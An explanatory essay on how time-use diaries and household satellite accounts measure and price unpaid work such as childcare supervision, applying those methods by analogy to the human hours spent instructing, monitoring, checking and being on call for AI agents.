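# Measuring the human time that AI oversight takes: what time-use surveys of unpaid work can teach

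## How time-use surveys count work that national accounts leave out

A time-use survey records how a sample of people spend their time, usually over one or two full days. Statistical offices use the results to study activities such as travel, sleep and leisure, and above all to count the unpaid housework and care that official measures of the economy leave out. People who supervise artificial intelligence (AI) systems also spend time that few records show, and the methods statisticians developed for household work may be one way to measure it.

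Minding a child and supervising an AI agent can both take time that leaves no record of its own. A parent cooking dinner while a small child plays in the next room listens for trouble and would leave the stove at a cry. Asked later what they were doing at six o'clock, the parent would probably say "cooking". The minding goes unrecorded because nobody pays for it. In an insurance office, a clerk sets an AI agent (a program that carries out a many-step task with little prompting) to match invoices against claims. While it runs, the clerk answers letters, looks over at the agent's window now and then, and twice answers a question from it. The payroll shows only a day of clerical work, because the employer pays for the whole day without dividing it up.

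### The production boundary and the third-person criterion

Statisticians calculate gross domestic product (GDP) from tables called national accounts, which most countries compile under a common set of international rules, the System of National Accounts (SNA). The rules set a production boundary, which separates activities whose output counts toward GDP from those whose output does not. The boundary includes all goods that households make for themselves and the work of paid cooks and cleaners, but excludes unpaid services that household members provide for one another. For example, if a family grows potatoes for its own meals, the potatoes count toward GDP but the work of cooking them does not.

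The line between work that national accounts count and work they leave out is a convention, and early statisticians disagreed about it. The National Research Council's *Home Production* (2005) describes a 1923 study of American incomes that valued housewives' services at 30.7 percent of market national income in 1909. The economist Arthur Pigou had argued for counting only what people could bring into relation with money. Simon Kuznets, whose work became the basis of the American accounts, also left housewives' services out, but he warned Congress in 1934 that national income was a poor guide to a nation's welfare.

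The modern reasons for the exclusion are mostly practical. According to Payne's *Recommendations for the effective measurement of unpaid household services*, a guidance note for the latest revision of the rules, including this work would make the accounts less useful for certain economic policies and analyses, and a large estimated item would make them harder to interpret. The rules already make one exception for services that nobody sells. Statisticians estimate the value of the housing services that homeowners produce for themselves, because the share of people who rent varies so much between countries that GDP figures would otherwise not be comparable.

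To decide which of the unpaid services left out of GDP are work, statisticians use the third-person criterion (many official texts write "third-party"), which Payne traces to the economist Margaret Reid in 1934. Under this test, an activity is work if you could pay someone else to do it for you. Cooking counts because a hired cook could make the meal, but sleeping and watching a film don't, because no one can rest or be entertained on your behalf. Payne adopts a stricter wording from 1977, under which the hired person's service must be worth as much to the household as the unpaid one. Taken literally, this could exclude reading your child a bedtime story, since a household may value a parent's reading more than a babysitter's. In practice, Payne asks only whether an equivalent service exists somewhere on the world's labour market.

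Under this test, an activity can count as work whether or not the person enjoys it. People who garden for pleasure and people who dislike it are both working, because either could hire a gardener. Payne defends this by arguing that nobody can observe satisfaction directly and that many people enjoy their paid jobs too.

By this standard, people do a great deal of unpaid work. Payne puts it at about 15 percent of people's total time, compared with about 20 percent for paid work. That averages 3.6 hours of unpaid work and 4.8 hours of paid work per 24-hour day, or about three unpaid hours for every four paid hours.

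In 2025 the United Nations Statistical Commission adopted a new edition of the national accounting rules, the 2025 SNA. It adds a chapter on well-being that covers unpaid household service work, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Gender Mainstreaming Highlights of the 56th Session of the Statistical Commission* (2025). These services remain outside the production boundary, but the new edition calls for a second set of figures alongside GDP. The ISWGNA's *Report of the Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts* (2023), which gives the recommendations of the international bodies that maintain the rules, describes "extended accounts" of unpaid household activities, measured in money and in physical units such as hours. The SNA is not enforceable, and the working group uses "extended" for accounts it does not expect every country to produce. It recommends that countries able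 and willing to compile them follow the common method so that their results can be compared.

*Measuring well-being*, a late draft of the well-being chapter from the UN Statistics Division, is a little more specific. It includes one model table in money and another in time, and recommends compiling the accounts separately for women and men. The wording may still change slightly, because the United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025* is a pre-edited version that a final edited text will replace. The UN Statistics Division's *National Accounts* page still offered that version in February 2026. At least one government wants to go further than the rules do. Bizikova and Atiq report that Bangladesh announced it would formally account for women's unpaid care and domestic work in GDP from the 2025–2026 fiscal year, using its national time-use survey as the source.

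### From one person's day to a national total

Payrolls and till receipts don't record the hours people work without pay, so the standard way to measure them is a time diary. The diary lists a day's activities in order, with start and end times, and their durations must add up to 24 hours.

A statistical office draws a random sample of people and, unlike in ordinary surveys, also samples days. It assigns each person a date and spreads the dates over weekdays, weekends and, ideally, the seasons, because people who chose their own day might pick a quiet one, when they had time to fill in a form. Payne notes that the Korean survey of 2014 used two days for each person and the Chinese surveys of 2008 and 2018 used one, and that the choice affects some results. The share of men who do any housework is significantly higher over two days, since a man who cooks every other evening is more likely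 to be recorded as cooking, but the average minutes per day need not change.

Next, people record what they did. Sullivan, Gershuny and Lamote de Grignon Perez, in *Time Use Diary Design for Our Times*, describe the diary from the British survey of 2015, which follows the Harmonised European Time Use Survey (HETUS), a common design for European countries. Each row is a slot of ten minutes. In separate columns the respondent writes, in their own words, the main thing they were doing, anything else they were doing at the same time, where they were, and whether they were alone or with someone they knew. The British version had two further columns, for the use of a phone, tablet or computer and for how much the person enjoyed the time. Researchers call the first two entries the primary and the secondary activity. An hour from the parent's evening might look like this:

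| Time | Main activity | Anything else | Where | With whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17:30–17:50 | Cooking dinner | Nothing | Home | Child |
| 17:50–18:00 | Cooking dinner | Helping with a puzzle | Home | Child |
| 18:00–18:20 | Cooking dinner | Listening to the radio | Home | Child |
| 18:20–18:30 | Eating | Talking to the child | Home | Child |

Each line of this invented example is an episode, which Sullivan and her co-authors define as a period in which nothing changes in any column. The parent's main activities in this hour include 50 minutes of cooking and no childcare. The second column adds the ten minutes with the puzzle as childcare, and perhaps the talk at dinner. Only the last column can show that the child was around for the full hour, and it does so only if the parent counts a child in the next room as company.

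Coders then give each activity the respondent describes a numeric code. The British coders used more than 120 categories. In 2016 the United Nations approved a revised International Classification of Activities for Time-Use Statistics (ICATUS) so that countries can compare results. Division 31 covers preparing food and meals, and division 41 covers childcare, including a separate code, 416, for minding children without actively doing anything for them. Europe and Latin America have their own regional classifications. The UN also publishes a guide to producing time-use statistics, first issued in 2005 and revised in 2024, and an expert group has been trying since 2018 to make national practices more alike. Payne thinks they are still far from harmonised, and points out that survey wording and categories differ even among the G7 countries.

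When someone does two kinds of work at once, researchers have to decide how many hours to count. Payne applies the third-person criterion again and asks how many people the household would have to hire. A live-in nanny can cook while looking after a child, so an hour of both counts as one hour. The same nanny would be less likely to nurse a frail grandfather as well, so an hour of childcare and adult care together may count as two, and a person's working hours can in principle exceed 24 in a day. If two parents are both at home listening for one child, only one of them counts as supervising, since one babysitter would be enough.

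The last step is weighting. A sample never matches the population exactly: some groups answer less often, and an office may collect extra weekend diaries on purpose. Statisticians give each diary a weight, *w*, roughly the number of person-days in the population that it stands for, and calculate the average minutes, *m*, in an activity as

(*w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*m*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ).

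Suppose that half the diaries fall on weekends and that people average 60 minutes of cooking on a weekday and 120 on a weekend day. The plain average is 90 minutes, but weighting the days five to two, as they occur in a week, lowers it to 77. Multiplying a weighted average by the size of the population gives a national total. In the British sample from spring 2023 that Sullivan's team analyse, adults, including those with no children, spent an average of 30 minutes a day on childcare as their main activity. For a country of roughly 54 million adults, that is about 27 million hours a day, or more than three million eight-hour shifts. The diary's column for secondary activities added another 31 minutes per adult, so a diary without it would have missed about half of the childcare that people reported.

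Full diaries are expensive because someone has to code every entry, and respondents find them tiring. Payne reports that most developed economies run national diary surveys only every five to ten years. Very busy people may not answer at all, which is a problem for a survey meant partly to show who is overworked. One response is the light diary, which researchers designed in the 1990s. It still covers the whole day, but respondents get a printed list of 30 to 40 activities and draw a line across the time slots that each one filled. This removes the need for coding and makes the form quicker to complete, but it records less detail. The original light diaries dropped the columns for place and company, and sometimes the one for secondary activities. Sullivan's group complain that international agencies now use "light diary" for a different instrument, a questionnaire that takes people through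 a short list of activities without showing them their day as a whole.

Stylised questions are cheaper still. They ask for a total from memory, for example "how many hours a week do you spend on cooking?" Several Latin American surveys ask a long series of such questions about the previous week. The answers don't have to add up to the length of a real week, and they often exceed it because people do several things at once. Payne accepts that statistical offices may choose these questions because of cost, and advises them to check the results regularly against diaries.

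That preference for diaries rests partly on comparisons that found them reliable against objective records, such as location data and images from cameras that respondents wore. But the two documents are less independent than they look. Jonathan Gershuny, a leading advocate of diaries, co-wrote the paper on diary design and contributed to Payne's note, and the design paper presents an online diary from its authors' own research centre. The main objection to diaries, which Payne's note itself raises, is that they draw attention to visible, physical activities and so understate responsibilities that only occasionally require action. A well-aimed question can pick up supervision that a diary misses. The American survey includes such a question for parents, and it has a very large effect on the totals.

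### AI oversight as work

AI oversight means the human work of instructing, monitoring, checking, correcting or stopping an AI system in use. No statistical office is known to have surveyed the time it takes, and no standard classification divides it into parts. A workable division has five parts, all of which the insurance clerk does in a morning. Instructing is telling the system what to do and giving it the files and permissions it needs. Monitoring is watching it run. Checking is reading what it has produced, and correcting is repairing that output, redirecting the system or stopping it. Being on call is staying available to do any of these, while doing something else or nothing.

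The third-person criterion matters more for people who use AI agents at home than for the clerk, who is already paid for the work. A person who has an agent compare energy tariffs or pay the bills is doing what ICATUS classes as household management, which is outside the production boundary, so the criterion is needed to separate work from everything else. In an office, the criterion shows whether an employer could hand oversight to somebody else, and so whether a market wage for it could exist.

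Checking and correcting pass most easily. Firms have long hired proofreaders, auditors and inspectors to find and repair mistakes in other people's work, and they can hire people to do the same for a machine's mistakes. The exceptions are cases where the reader needs to learn from the material. A student who goes through an AI tutor's explanation to learn from it cannot hire someone else to do the learning. When a rule requires a particular professional's signature, the work still passes, but only people with the same licence can substitute.

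Whether time spent instructing an AI system counts as work depends on how much of the task is deciding what one wants. Payne similarly counts the time a person spends arranging a holiday only if somebody else could have done it with the same result. An assistant can tell an agent to find flights to Lisbon under a certain price, but the traveller has to decide whether to go. Much of what people type to an AI system mixes instructions with decisions of this kind, and people often discover what they want by seeing the system's response, so any line drawn between the two will be somewhat arbitrary.

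Monitoring an AI agent counts as work because an employer could pay someone to do it, as employers already pay people to watch security cameras. Watching an agent out of curiosity counts too, by the same reasoning that counts gardening for pleasure as work. This is harder to accept than it was for gardening, because the hedge gets cut whether or not the gardener enjoys it. If there was no practical reason for anyone to watch the agent, the watching produced nothing that a hired person could replace.

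Being on call also passes the test, since some paid jobs consist largely of waiting, but it is harder to say how much work it amounts to. Under Payne's rule for simultaneous work, the amount depends on how many people one would have to hire. If ten clerks each give partial attention to one agent for an hour, and one hired watcher could monitor all ten agents, then the ten clerk-hours of availability count as one hour of replaceable work. The figure rises towards ten if the agents need help at the same moments, or if only the clerk who set the task understands it well enough to help.

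The household method carries over to AI oversight only if someone can observe the hours and put a price on them.

The first is hard even for an attentive diarist. Suppose that the clerk's agent runs from nine until noon and that the clerk spends 25 minutes reading its output, correcting it and answering the agent's questions. Those 25 minutes are active oversight. The full three hours, about seven times as long, are staffed hours, the period when someone is on duty to oversee the system. A typical diary would record neither figure, because it codes the whole morning as paid work. Finer codes would not fully solve the problem, since a 40-second answer is too short to register in a ten-minute slot, and the device column would show only that the clerk was at a computer. Existing classifications also have no good place for the information that people produce for one another online, such as Wikipedia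 articles, which Payne lists among unpaid services. The clerk's time is easier to measure than the parent's in one respect, because the agent's software can keep an activity log, a time-stamped record of what its user does. The log would include the 40-second answer but would not show whether the clerk was paying attention in between.

Pricing the time is difficult even for the clerk, who has an hourly wage, unlike the parent. The wage covers the letters as well as the agent, so someone has to decide how much of a shared hour belongs to each. Statisticians who price housework use either what the person could have earned in that time or what a substitute would cost, and the two figures can differ widely. For a specialist who checks an AI system's routine output, the first figure is a specialist's pay. The second might be much lower, unless only a specialist would notice the errors.

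## Putting a price on unpaid hours: the household satellite account

A diary survey can measure how many hours a country's adults spend cooking, cleaning and looking after children, but statisticians have to put a price on those hours before they can compare them with GDP. They do this in a satellite account, a set of figures published beside the national accounts to cover activity the main accounts exclude. Because the figures stay separate, statisticians can try methods they would consider too uncertain for GDP.

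### From hours to money

Almost all studies of unpaid housework use the input method, which adds up everything a household puts into a service:

value of output = (hours × wage) + capital services + purchased inputs

Capital services are a year's use of durable goods such as ovens and cars. They are valued as the value the goods lose that year plus a return on the money tied up in them. *Including unpaid household activities* (van de Ven, Zwijnenburg and De Queljoe 2018), a study of the G7 economies for the OECD, assumes a return of 4 percent a year. At that rate, a new $1,000 oven that lasts ten years provides about $140 of capital services in its first year, made up of $100 in lost value and a $40 return.

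Purchased inputs, such as flour and petrol, are things the household uses up. They count toward the value of a meal or a journey, but not toward what the household adds to GDP, because GDP already includes them. *Introducing Expanded Indicators in the U.S. Household Production Economic Statistics* (Bridgman, 2026) values the meals that Americans prepared at home in 2024 at about $2.85 trillion. Ingredients made up $1.48 trillion, and the cooks and their equipment added the other $1.37 trillion.

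Labour is by far the largest part of the value households add, so the result depends mostly on the hours and the wage. In the G7 estimates, capital services come to between 1.9 and 3.2 percent of GDP. In *Accounting for Household Production*, Landefeld, Fraumeni and Vojtech (2009) took hours from the American Time Use Survey, a national diary survey that began in 2003, sorted them into seven activities and matched each activity with the hourly wage in a similar industry. The table below lists their hours and wages for 2004, with their product in the last column.

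| Activity | Hours a week per adult | Hourly wage | Value a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3.9 | $7.84 | $31 |
| Housework | 5.2 | $9.51 | $49 |
| Odd jobs | 4.5 | $14.82 | $67 |
| Gardening | 1.5 | $12.04 | $18 |
| Shopping | 3.2 | $8.91 | $29 |
| Childcare | 3.1 | $9.76 | $30 |
| Travel | 3.6 | $8.91 | $32 |
| Total | 25.0 | | $256 |

A value of $256 a week for each of roughly 216 million adults comes to about $2.87 trillion over 52 weeks, or 24 percent of that year's GDP. Some of the matches between activities and wages are rough. An hour of driving, for example, is valued at the average wage in leisure and hospitality.

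The output method starts instead from the services a household produces. The statistician counts them, multiplies the quantity by the market price of similar services, and subtracts the cost of purchased inputs. Britain's Office for National Statistics has done this for several services, according to the United Nations' *Guidance note on Unpaid Household Service Work*. It values the calories people eat at home at a price per calorie from eating out, and the miles they drive themselves at a price per mile. For childcare, it multiplies the number of children by 24 hours a day, subtracts the hours they spend in formal childcare, and values the rest at the wage of a live-in nanny. It includes the hours when the children are asleep because someone must still be there.

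In principle, both methods should give the same total. The output method better tracks shifts between home and market, such as from cooking to takeaways, because it values both at market prices. But it needs far more data. The input method can work with a time-use survey and a wage survey, while the output method may need ten sources to cover five services. Folbre adds in *What Care Produces* that it is hard even to define all the separate outputs of unpaid work. The UN note therefore makes the input method the minimum standard and recommends the output method as a check on it.

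### Which wage to use

The table above uses a different wage for each activity. Landefeld's team also ran the same hours through four other sets of wages.

| Wage for an unpaid hour, US 2004 | Value of unpaid labour | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Federal minimum wage | $1.44 trillion | 12% |
| Housekeeper's wage | $2.22 trillion | 19% |
| Specialist wages, with a discount for quality | $2.41 trillion | 21% |
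| Specialist wages | $2.87 trillion | 24% |
| Average pay of all workers | $7.27 trillion | 62% |

The highest estimate is five times the lowest, although both use the same hours. The G7 estimates for 2015 vary almost as widely. Van de Ven and colleagues value unpaid household work at between 14.7 percent of GDP in Canada and 25.6 percent in Italy when they use the pay of domestic and childcare workers and include capital services. When they use the economy-wide average wage, the estimates range from 43.7 percent in Japan to 68.6 percent in Germany.

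These numbers reflect two ideas of what an hour is worth. Opportunity-cost valuation uses what the person could otherwise have earned or produced in that hour, while replacement-cost valuation uses what it would cost to hire someone to do the task. Suppose a lawyer who earns $100 an hour spends two hours cleaning a flat, and a cleaner charges $20 an hour. The cleaning is worth $200 at opportunity cost and $40 at replacement cost.

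The case for opportunity cost is that it reflects the choice the lawyer faced. Someone deciding whether to clean or hire a cleaner compares the cleaner's charge with what they could earn or enjoy in the same two hours. Schreyer and Diewert, quoted in the OECD study, recommend opportunity cost for people who can choose their working hours, if the aim is to measure welfare. They recommend replacement cost for people who cannot sell another hour, such as the unemployed and the retired.

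Under the opportunity cost method, the price depends on who does the cleaning. A shop assistant on $15 an hour who cleaned an identical flat equally well would have produced $30 worth of cleaning, against the lawyer's $200. National surveys usually avoid this by applying one average wage to everybody, but then the figure no longer describes anyone's real choice. The lawyer may also have cleaned partly to take a break from contracts, in which case some of the $200 is the value of the break. The National Research Council's panel on these accounts rejected opportunity cost partly for this reason. Landefeld and colleagues report the panel's argument that well-paid physicians garden and cook because they enjoy it, and that the method ignores the enjoyment people also get from paid work.

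Van de Ven's team describe an attempt to correct for this using the moods people report in some diary surveys. In the United States, 25.6 percent of people were in a negative state of mind during paid work, compared with 11.6 percent during unpaid work. If wages compensate people for unpleasantness, an hour of unpaid work should be worth a little under half an hour's pay. For the five G7 countries with data, this gives totals of 20 to 40 percent of GDP, between the results of the two usual methods. But how people feel about the work is weak evidence of what anyone would pay for the result.

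Replacement cost avoids the problem of the lawyer and the shop assistant, but the statistician still has to decide whom the household would hire. One option is a generalist, a housekeeper who does a bit of everything. A family would probably be more likely to do this than to hire seven specialists. The calculation also requires only the total number of hours, so the result does not change when a new survey classes an hour of hedge-cutting as odd jobs instead of gardening. Folbre objects that housekeeping is one of the worst-paid occupations in the United States, partly because of a long history of sorting workers by sex, race and citizenship. An account that uses the housekeeper's wage includes the effects of that history in its estimate of what unpaid work is worth. The method is also somewhat circular, because families that do their own care work reduce the demand for paid carers, which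 lowers the wage that statisticians then use to value the families' work.

A specialist wage for each task comes closest to the task's market price, and it puts a higher value on an hour of doing the accounts than on an hour of washing up. But specialists are usually faster and better than amateurs. If a professional cleaner needed only an hour and a half for the lawyer's flat, replacing the lawyer's work would cost $30, not $40. Landefeld and his co-authors made the same correction nationally by counting only 75 percent of the specialist's wage for cooking, cleaning, odd jobs and gardening. They made no deduction for shopping, childcare or travel. The discount cut the total by $460 billion, and they admit that the 75 percent figure was arbitrary.

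The choice of wage affects trends less than levels, at least in Landefeld's account. From 1985 to 2004, GDP before adjustment for inflation grew by 5.5 percent a year. With housework included, it grew by 5.2 or 5.3 percent, whichever wage the researchers used. The OECD economists found a larger difference between wages after removing inflation. For 1975 to 2016, including housework lowers average annual American growth from 2.80 percent to 2.46 percent at replacement cost and to 2.15 percent at opportunity cost. This is probably because the average wage rose faster than the housekeeper's. In Landefeld's figures, that faster rise partly hid the slow growth in unpaid hours, but removing inflation also removes the rise in wages.

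### Why the United Nations prefers replacement cost

National accounts record exchange values, the amounts for which things change hands. The United Nations note favors replacement cost because it comes closest to such a price. Opportunity cost may exceed the market price, since people sometimes value their own work at more than they would have to pay someone else to do it. The note describes opportunity cost as useful to someone deciding whether to do a job or hire help, but less relevant to national accounts. Under wording that the United Nations proposed for the 2025 SNA, countries would also value unpaid household services at exchange value, as they do other output that nobody sells.

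The note recommends using specialist wages, but not those of highly qualified people. For home repairs it suggests an apprentice's or general labourer's pay, because a qualified tradesperson earns a premium for skills that most householders lack. The note defines replacement cost using after-tax wages, as the OECD study does, but its final recommendations call for gross wages, which would give a higher total.

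The note has no real solution for differences in quality and productivity. A nursery worker looking after ten children provides more childcare in an hour than a parent with one child, though the parent may well give better care. A professional cook is faster than most people cooking at home. Nobody can measure all these differences, so the usual practice is to assume they don't exist. Van de Ven and colleagues think this probably overvalues unpaid work, perhaps by a lot. The UN note repeats much of their discussion but says only that the result may be wrong, because some home cooking is better than a restaurant's. Folbre leans towards the opposite view for care, where attachment and knowledge of a particular person can make an unpaid carer more productive than a paid one.

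There is no agreed way to measure how the productivity of housework changes over time, so the UN note tells countries to assume that an hour of it produces as much as it always did. The OECD economists made the same assumption but called it "hardly plausible", given how much household appliances have improved.

### The price of an on-call hour

All of these estimates depend on which hours the statistician counts. In *Valuing Unpaid Child Care in the U.S.*, Suh and Folbre (2016) recalculated the American account to include supervisory childcare, the time when a parent is responsible for a child but not actively looking after them. They left out supervision that overlapped with other productive work, so an hour spent cooking dinner within earshot of a child counts only once. Including unpaid work raised GDP by about 26 percent in earlier accounts and by about 43 percent in theirs.

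Supervision explains only part of the increase. The researchers also used different wages for different kinds of active childcare, and adjusted for the carer's education and the number of children per adult. In her summary of the work, Revaluing Care's *The Temporal Constraints of Child Care* (2015), Folbre describes these other changes as smaller.

For a supervisory hour they used the federal minimum wage, which in 2004 was $5.15, a little over half of the $9.76 that Landefeld's team used for childcare. Folbre comments only that this is "less than many babysitters earn", which suggests that they meant it as a cautious lower limit. Caution makes sense because supervisory hours greatly outnumber hours of active care, so a small change in their price changes the total a lot. Strict replacement cost would give a higher wage, since babysitters generally charge the same whether the child is awake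 or asleep. But a parent on call in the evening can read or watch television, and it seems odd to value that hour as highly as one spent bathing a toddler.

The choice of denominator can also make the fall from 43 percent look larger than it is. Bridgman puts household production in 2024 at 16 percent of extended GDP, which is about 19 percent of conventional GDP. Bridgman's account also leaves out several things that earlier ones counted, such as pleasure boats and the use of cars for commuting. Commuting is excluded because nobody can hire someone else to do it for them.

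### Paid and unpaid hours of AI oversight

The insurance clerk's time doesn't need such an estimate to be counted in GDP, because the clerk's wage is already in the accounts. If a statistician priced the clerk's 25 minutes of active oversight and added the result to GDP, those minutes would be counted twice. The accounts lack only a record of how the clerk's time is split between overseeing the agent and working on the letters.

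This calls for a different sort of satellite account, like the well-known ones for tourism, health and education, which mostly regroup spending that the main accounts already contain. An account of paid AI oversight would do the same, so it could show a very large total without changing GDP. It would also need a rule for time that serves two purposes. Bridgman faces a similar problem with household appliances and, for lack of better information, assigns half of their use to cooking and half to housework. An employer with activity logs could probably divide the clerk's time more accurately.

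The output method may also suit AI oversight better than it suits housework. Software can count the drafts that someone has approved, and proofreaders already charge by the page. But a count gives a careless approval the same value as a careful reading.

Unpaid checking is the closer parallel to housework. Say an airline's chatbot rebooks a passenger after a cancelled flight, and the passenger notices that the new ticket is for the wrong airport and gets it changed. A travel agent or call-centre worker would once have been paid to do that checking. The UN note already covers cases much like this one: it includes online administration under household management because websites have replaced clerks, and it counts shopping partly to capture the time customers spend producing some of a service themselves. A time-use survey could record the ten minutes the passenger spent, and a customer-service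 wage would be a reasonable price for them.

The time a patient spends checking an AI-written summary of an appointment is harder to price. A records clerk could compare the list of drugs with the prescription, so that part of the checking has a replacement cost. But only the patient can check whether the summary is right about what they told the doctor, so that part fails the third-person criterion and has no replacement wage. Valuing the time at its opportunity cost would still produce a number, but it would make a rich patient's correction worth more than a poor patient's correction of the same mistake.

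When staff check AI output in the evening without extra pay, GDP already includes the value of that work because their employer sells the result. Putting a price on those hours, as a satellite account does for unpaid household work, would count that value twice. The hours themselves are missing from the count of hours worked, so each hour of work appears to produce more than it does.

Opportunity cost also means something different for people on a salary. Suppose the lawyer now works for a firm that pays the equivalent of $100 an hour, and spends two hours of the working day checking contracts that an AI system has drafted. The lawyer's salary stays the same, so the opportunity cost falls on the firm, which loses whatever else the lawyer would have produced. If the firm bills clients $300 an hour and has other work waiting, the checking could cost it up to $600 in lost fees. On a quiet afternoon,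 it may cost almost nothing. The $200 the firm pays the lawyer for those two hours matches the opportunity cost only if an extra hour of the lawyer's work would bring in about $100.

Economists often assume that, over time, wages roughly match the value of what workers produce, because a firm whose lawyers brought in much more than they cost would hire more of them. The wage is therefore a fair guide to the value of time spent checking AI drafts if the firm expected the checking and hired people to do it. It is a poor guide when drafts arrive faster than the firm can recruit, because each hour of checking then displaces other work that only the same few specialists can do.

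Replacement cost is also hard to estimate here, because a substitute may take longer or miss more errors. If a paralegal on $40 an hour could check the contracts as well as the lawyer in the same two hours, the replacement cost would be $80. If the paralegal needed three hours to find the same errors, it would be $120, and if the paralegal could not find them at all, the firm would have to pay for another lawyer. Adjusting for quality therefore raises the price, whereas in housework it usually lowers it, because the hired substitute is usually more skilled than the householder.

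## Counting time on call: the American childcare question

Margaret Reid, the economist who proposed the third-person criterion, also described the kind of housework that is hardest to count. She wrote in 1934 that a mother may have nothing to do at a given moment, but "she is continually on call", and much of her apparent leisure has a "string attached". Suh and Folbre (2022) quote the passage in *The Responsibilities of Parental Childcare* and add that American surveys barely measured such time before 2003. That year, interviewers for the new American Time Use Survey began asking parents when a child was "in your care". By this measure, parents spent about three times as long on call as they did actively looking after their children.

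### Why people leave supervision out

In earlier American surveys, interviewers went through the previous day with each person and asked about every activity, "What else were you doing?" Few parents answered "keeping an eye on my daughter". People mentioned the radio, the television or a conversation. Like the diary, the question was about what people did, so it missed most supervision. Folbre (2021), in *Quantifying Care*, a study for the United Nations agency UN Women, notes that some surveys have a category for "passive care", but calls a passive activity a contradiction in terms.

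Allard, Bianchi and colleagues (2007), in *Comparing childcare measures in the ATUS and earlier time-diary studies*, show how much the wording of the childcare question matters. They compared about 10,400 parents in the new American Time Use Survey (ATUS) with about 940 in the National Survey of Parents, a telephone diary survey from 2000 that used the older wording. All the parents had a child under 13 at home.

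| Average hours a day | National Survey of Parents, 2000 | American Time Use Survey, 2003–04 |
|---|---|---|
| Childcare as the main activity | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Time with children | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Secondary childcare | 0.8 | 5.8 |

The first two rows match closely, so the two groups of parents probably spent their days in much the same way. The sevenfold gap in the third row must come mostly from the difference in the surveys' questions. If anything, the table understates the gap, because the older survey counted secondary care of anyone under 18 and the new one only of children under 13. When parents had a child with them, they reported secondary childcare in 6 percent of episodes in the older survey and 92 percent in the new one. Allard and colleagues warn against joining the two sets of figures into one series, which would make supervision appear to have grown sevenfold in three years.

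The older question works better when the form gives an example. The 1997 Australian survey had a code for "minding children" and gave childcare on the form as an example of a secondary activity. *Harmonising extended measures of parental childcare* (Mullan and Craig, 2009) compares two-parent families with young children and estimates that mothers spent 3.6 hours a day on secondary childcare in Australia, 1.3 in Britain and 0.6 in Italy. Only the Italian form did not give childcare as an example. Mullan and Craig doubt that the examples explain the differences, since the Australian and British forms both had them and the Australian figure is nearly three times the British one. But three countries are too few to separate the effect of the form from differences in national habits. In a later brief, UN Women reports that surveys with concrete examples of supervision produce much higher estimates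 than surveys without them.

### How the American question works

The "in your care" question comes after the diary, which lists what the person did from 4 a.m. one day until 4 a.m. the next. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey Questionnaire* (2021), the interviewer asks which child under 13 got up first and when, and which went to bed last and when. The interviewer then reads those two times back and asks "at which times or during which activities" in between a child was in the parent's care. The parent picks out diary entries, and the interviewer asks if there were any others. "All day" is also accepted. If a parent with young children picks nothing, the interviewer checks why, since the children may have been away.

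With this method, parents go back over their activities, such as cooking, answering email and watching the news, and say which they did while a child was in their care, so they don't have to think of supervision as something they did.

The survey's designers wanted to count the time when a parent could physically help a child who got hurt. *Secondary Childcare in the ATUS* (Stewart and Allard, 2015) explains that the parent must be nearby and have a general idea of what the child is doing, but need not be in the same room. A question that spelled this out would have been too long for a telephone interview, so the designers looked for a short phrase. They compared "in your care" with "keeping tabs on", "responsible for" and "looking after", which Statistics Canada used in a similar survey. They did this in cognitive tests, in which researchers ask a small group of people how they understood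 a question and arrived at their answers. "In your care" came closest to what the designers meant. "Responsible for" has a wider meaning, since parents may feel responsible for a child who is at school. *Minding the Children* (Schwartz) describes a further study of how well people could recall the times when children were in their care, after which the researchers recommended the wording for the survey.

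The tests also showed that some people counted the hours when they or their children were asleep, and others did not. To treat everyone alike, the Bureau leaves out any time when the parent was asleep or all the young children in the household had gone to bed for the night. Naps still count, because interviewers don't ask about them.

The rule makes the answers consistent, but parents can still be on duty at night. Folbre notes that in the United States the law may treat leaving a child under ten alone as neglect, even if the child is asleep. Mullan and Craig see no conceptual reason for the exclusion, because a parent who is awake in the evening is still watching over a sleeping child.

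### Testing the answers

Stewart and Allard examined answers that about 8,900 parents gave in 2003 and 2004. On average, the parents spent 1.8 hours a day on childcare as their main activity and 5.8 hours on secondary childcare. Mothers averaged 6.8 hours of secondary childcare and fathers averaged 4.6.

Two patterns in the answers looked suspicious. No child under 13 was present in about a quarter of the episodes that parents listed as secondary childcare. Also, 23 percent of parents said a child had been in their care "all day", and another 26 percent reported at least one unbroken block of eight hours or more. The researchers thought these percentages seemed high.

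Children are missing from some episodes of secondary childcare because the survey counts a child at home as present only if the child is in the same room as the parent. Nearly 90 percent of the episodes without a child took place in the parent's own home, and over half were housework, as one would expect if the child was in the garden or watching television in another room. Parents and children were nearly always together on outings, when they would need to be. For example, a child was present in 93 percent of the shopping episodes that parents listed as secondary childcare.

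Most of the "all day" answers were plausible too. Only 4 percent of parents gave that answer on probable school days. Those who gave it had spent about 8 hours with their children, compared with 3.6 hours for the rest. But some parents may have said it to finish the interview faster. Among mothers who listed fewer than ten activities in the diary, 57 percent said "all day", compared with 25 percent of those who listed 40 or more. Stewart and Allard also calculated how much of the variation in whether parents reported a block of eight hours or more was due to the interview itself, chiefly who conducted it. The result ranged from 5 to 31 percent, depending on the order in which they entered the factors. They conclude that the interview mattered very little, but that is true only of the lower figure.

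Stewart and Allard then removed answers that seemed inconsistent with the parent's other answers. Leaving out care during school hours, when the youngest child was at least six and the parent had not reported being with a child in the middle of the day, lowered the average by about two minutes. Leaving out the answers of parents who had not been with a child at any point in the day lowered it by five. The largest change, ten minutes, came from removing episodes away from home with no child present, such as a parent driving alone while reporting a child in their care. Some answers failed more than one check, so the combined reduction was 16 minutes a day, or about 5 percent. They give this as the upper limit on how much the survey overstates secondary childcare.

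That limit applies only to errors that contradict something else in the interview. Suppose one parent reads upstairs for three hours on a Sunday afternoon while the other minds the children. The parent who was reading could say the children were "in my care" the whole time, and nothing else in the interview would conflict with it. Most of the time without a child present was spent at home, where the researchers had no comparable check. They also could not find hours that parents forgot, so their result doesn't show whether the survey understates supervision. The other parent's diary might help with both problems, but the survey interviews only one person in each household. Stewart and Allard both worked for the Bureau that sponsors the survey. Even Folbre, who favours the question, wrote in *Responsibility Time* (2020) that it was not clear how accurate the answers were.

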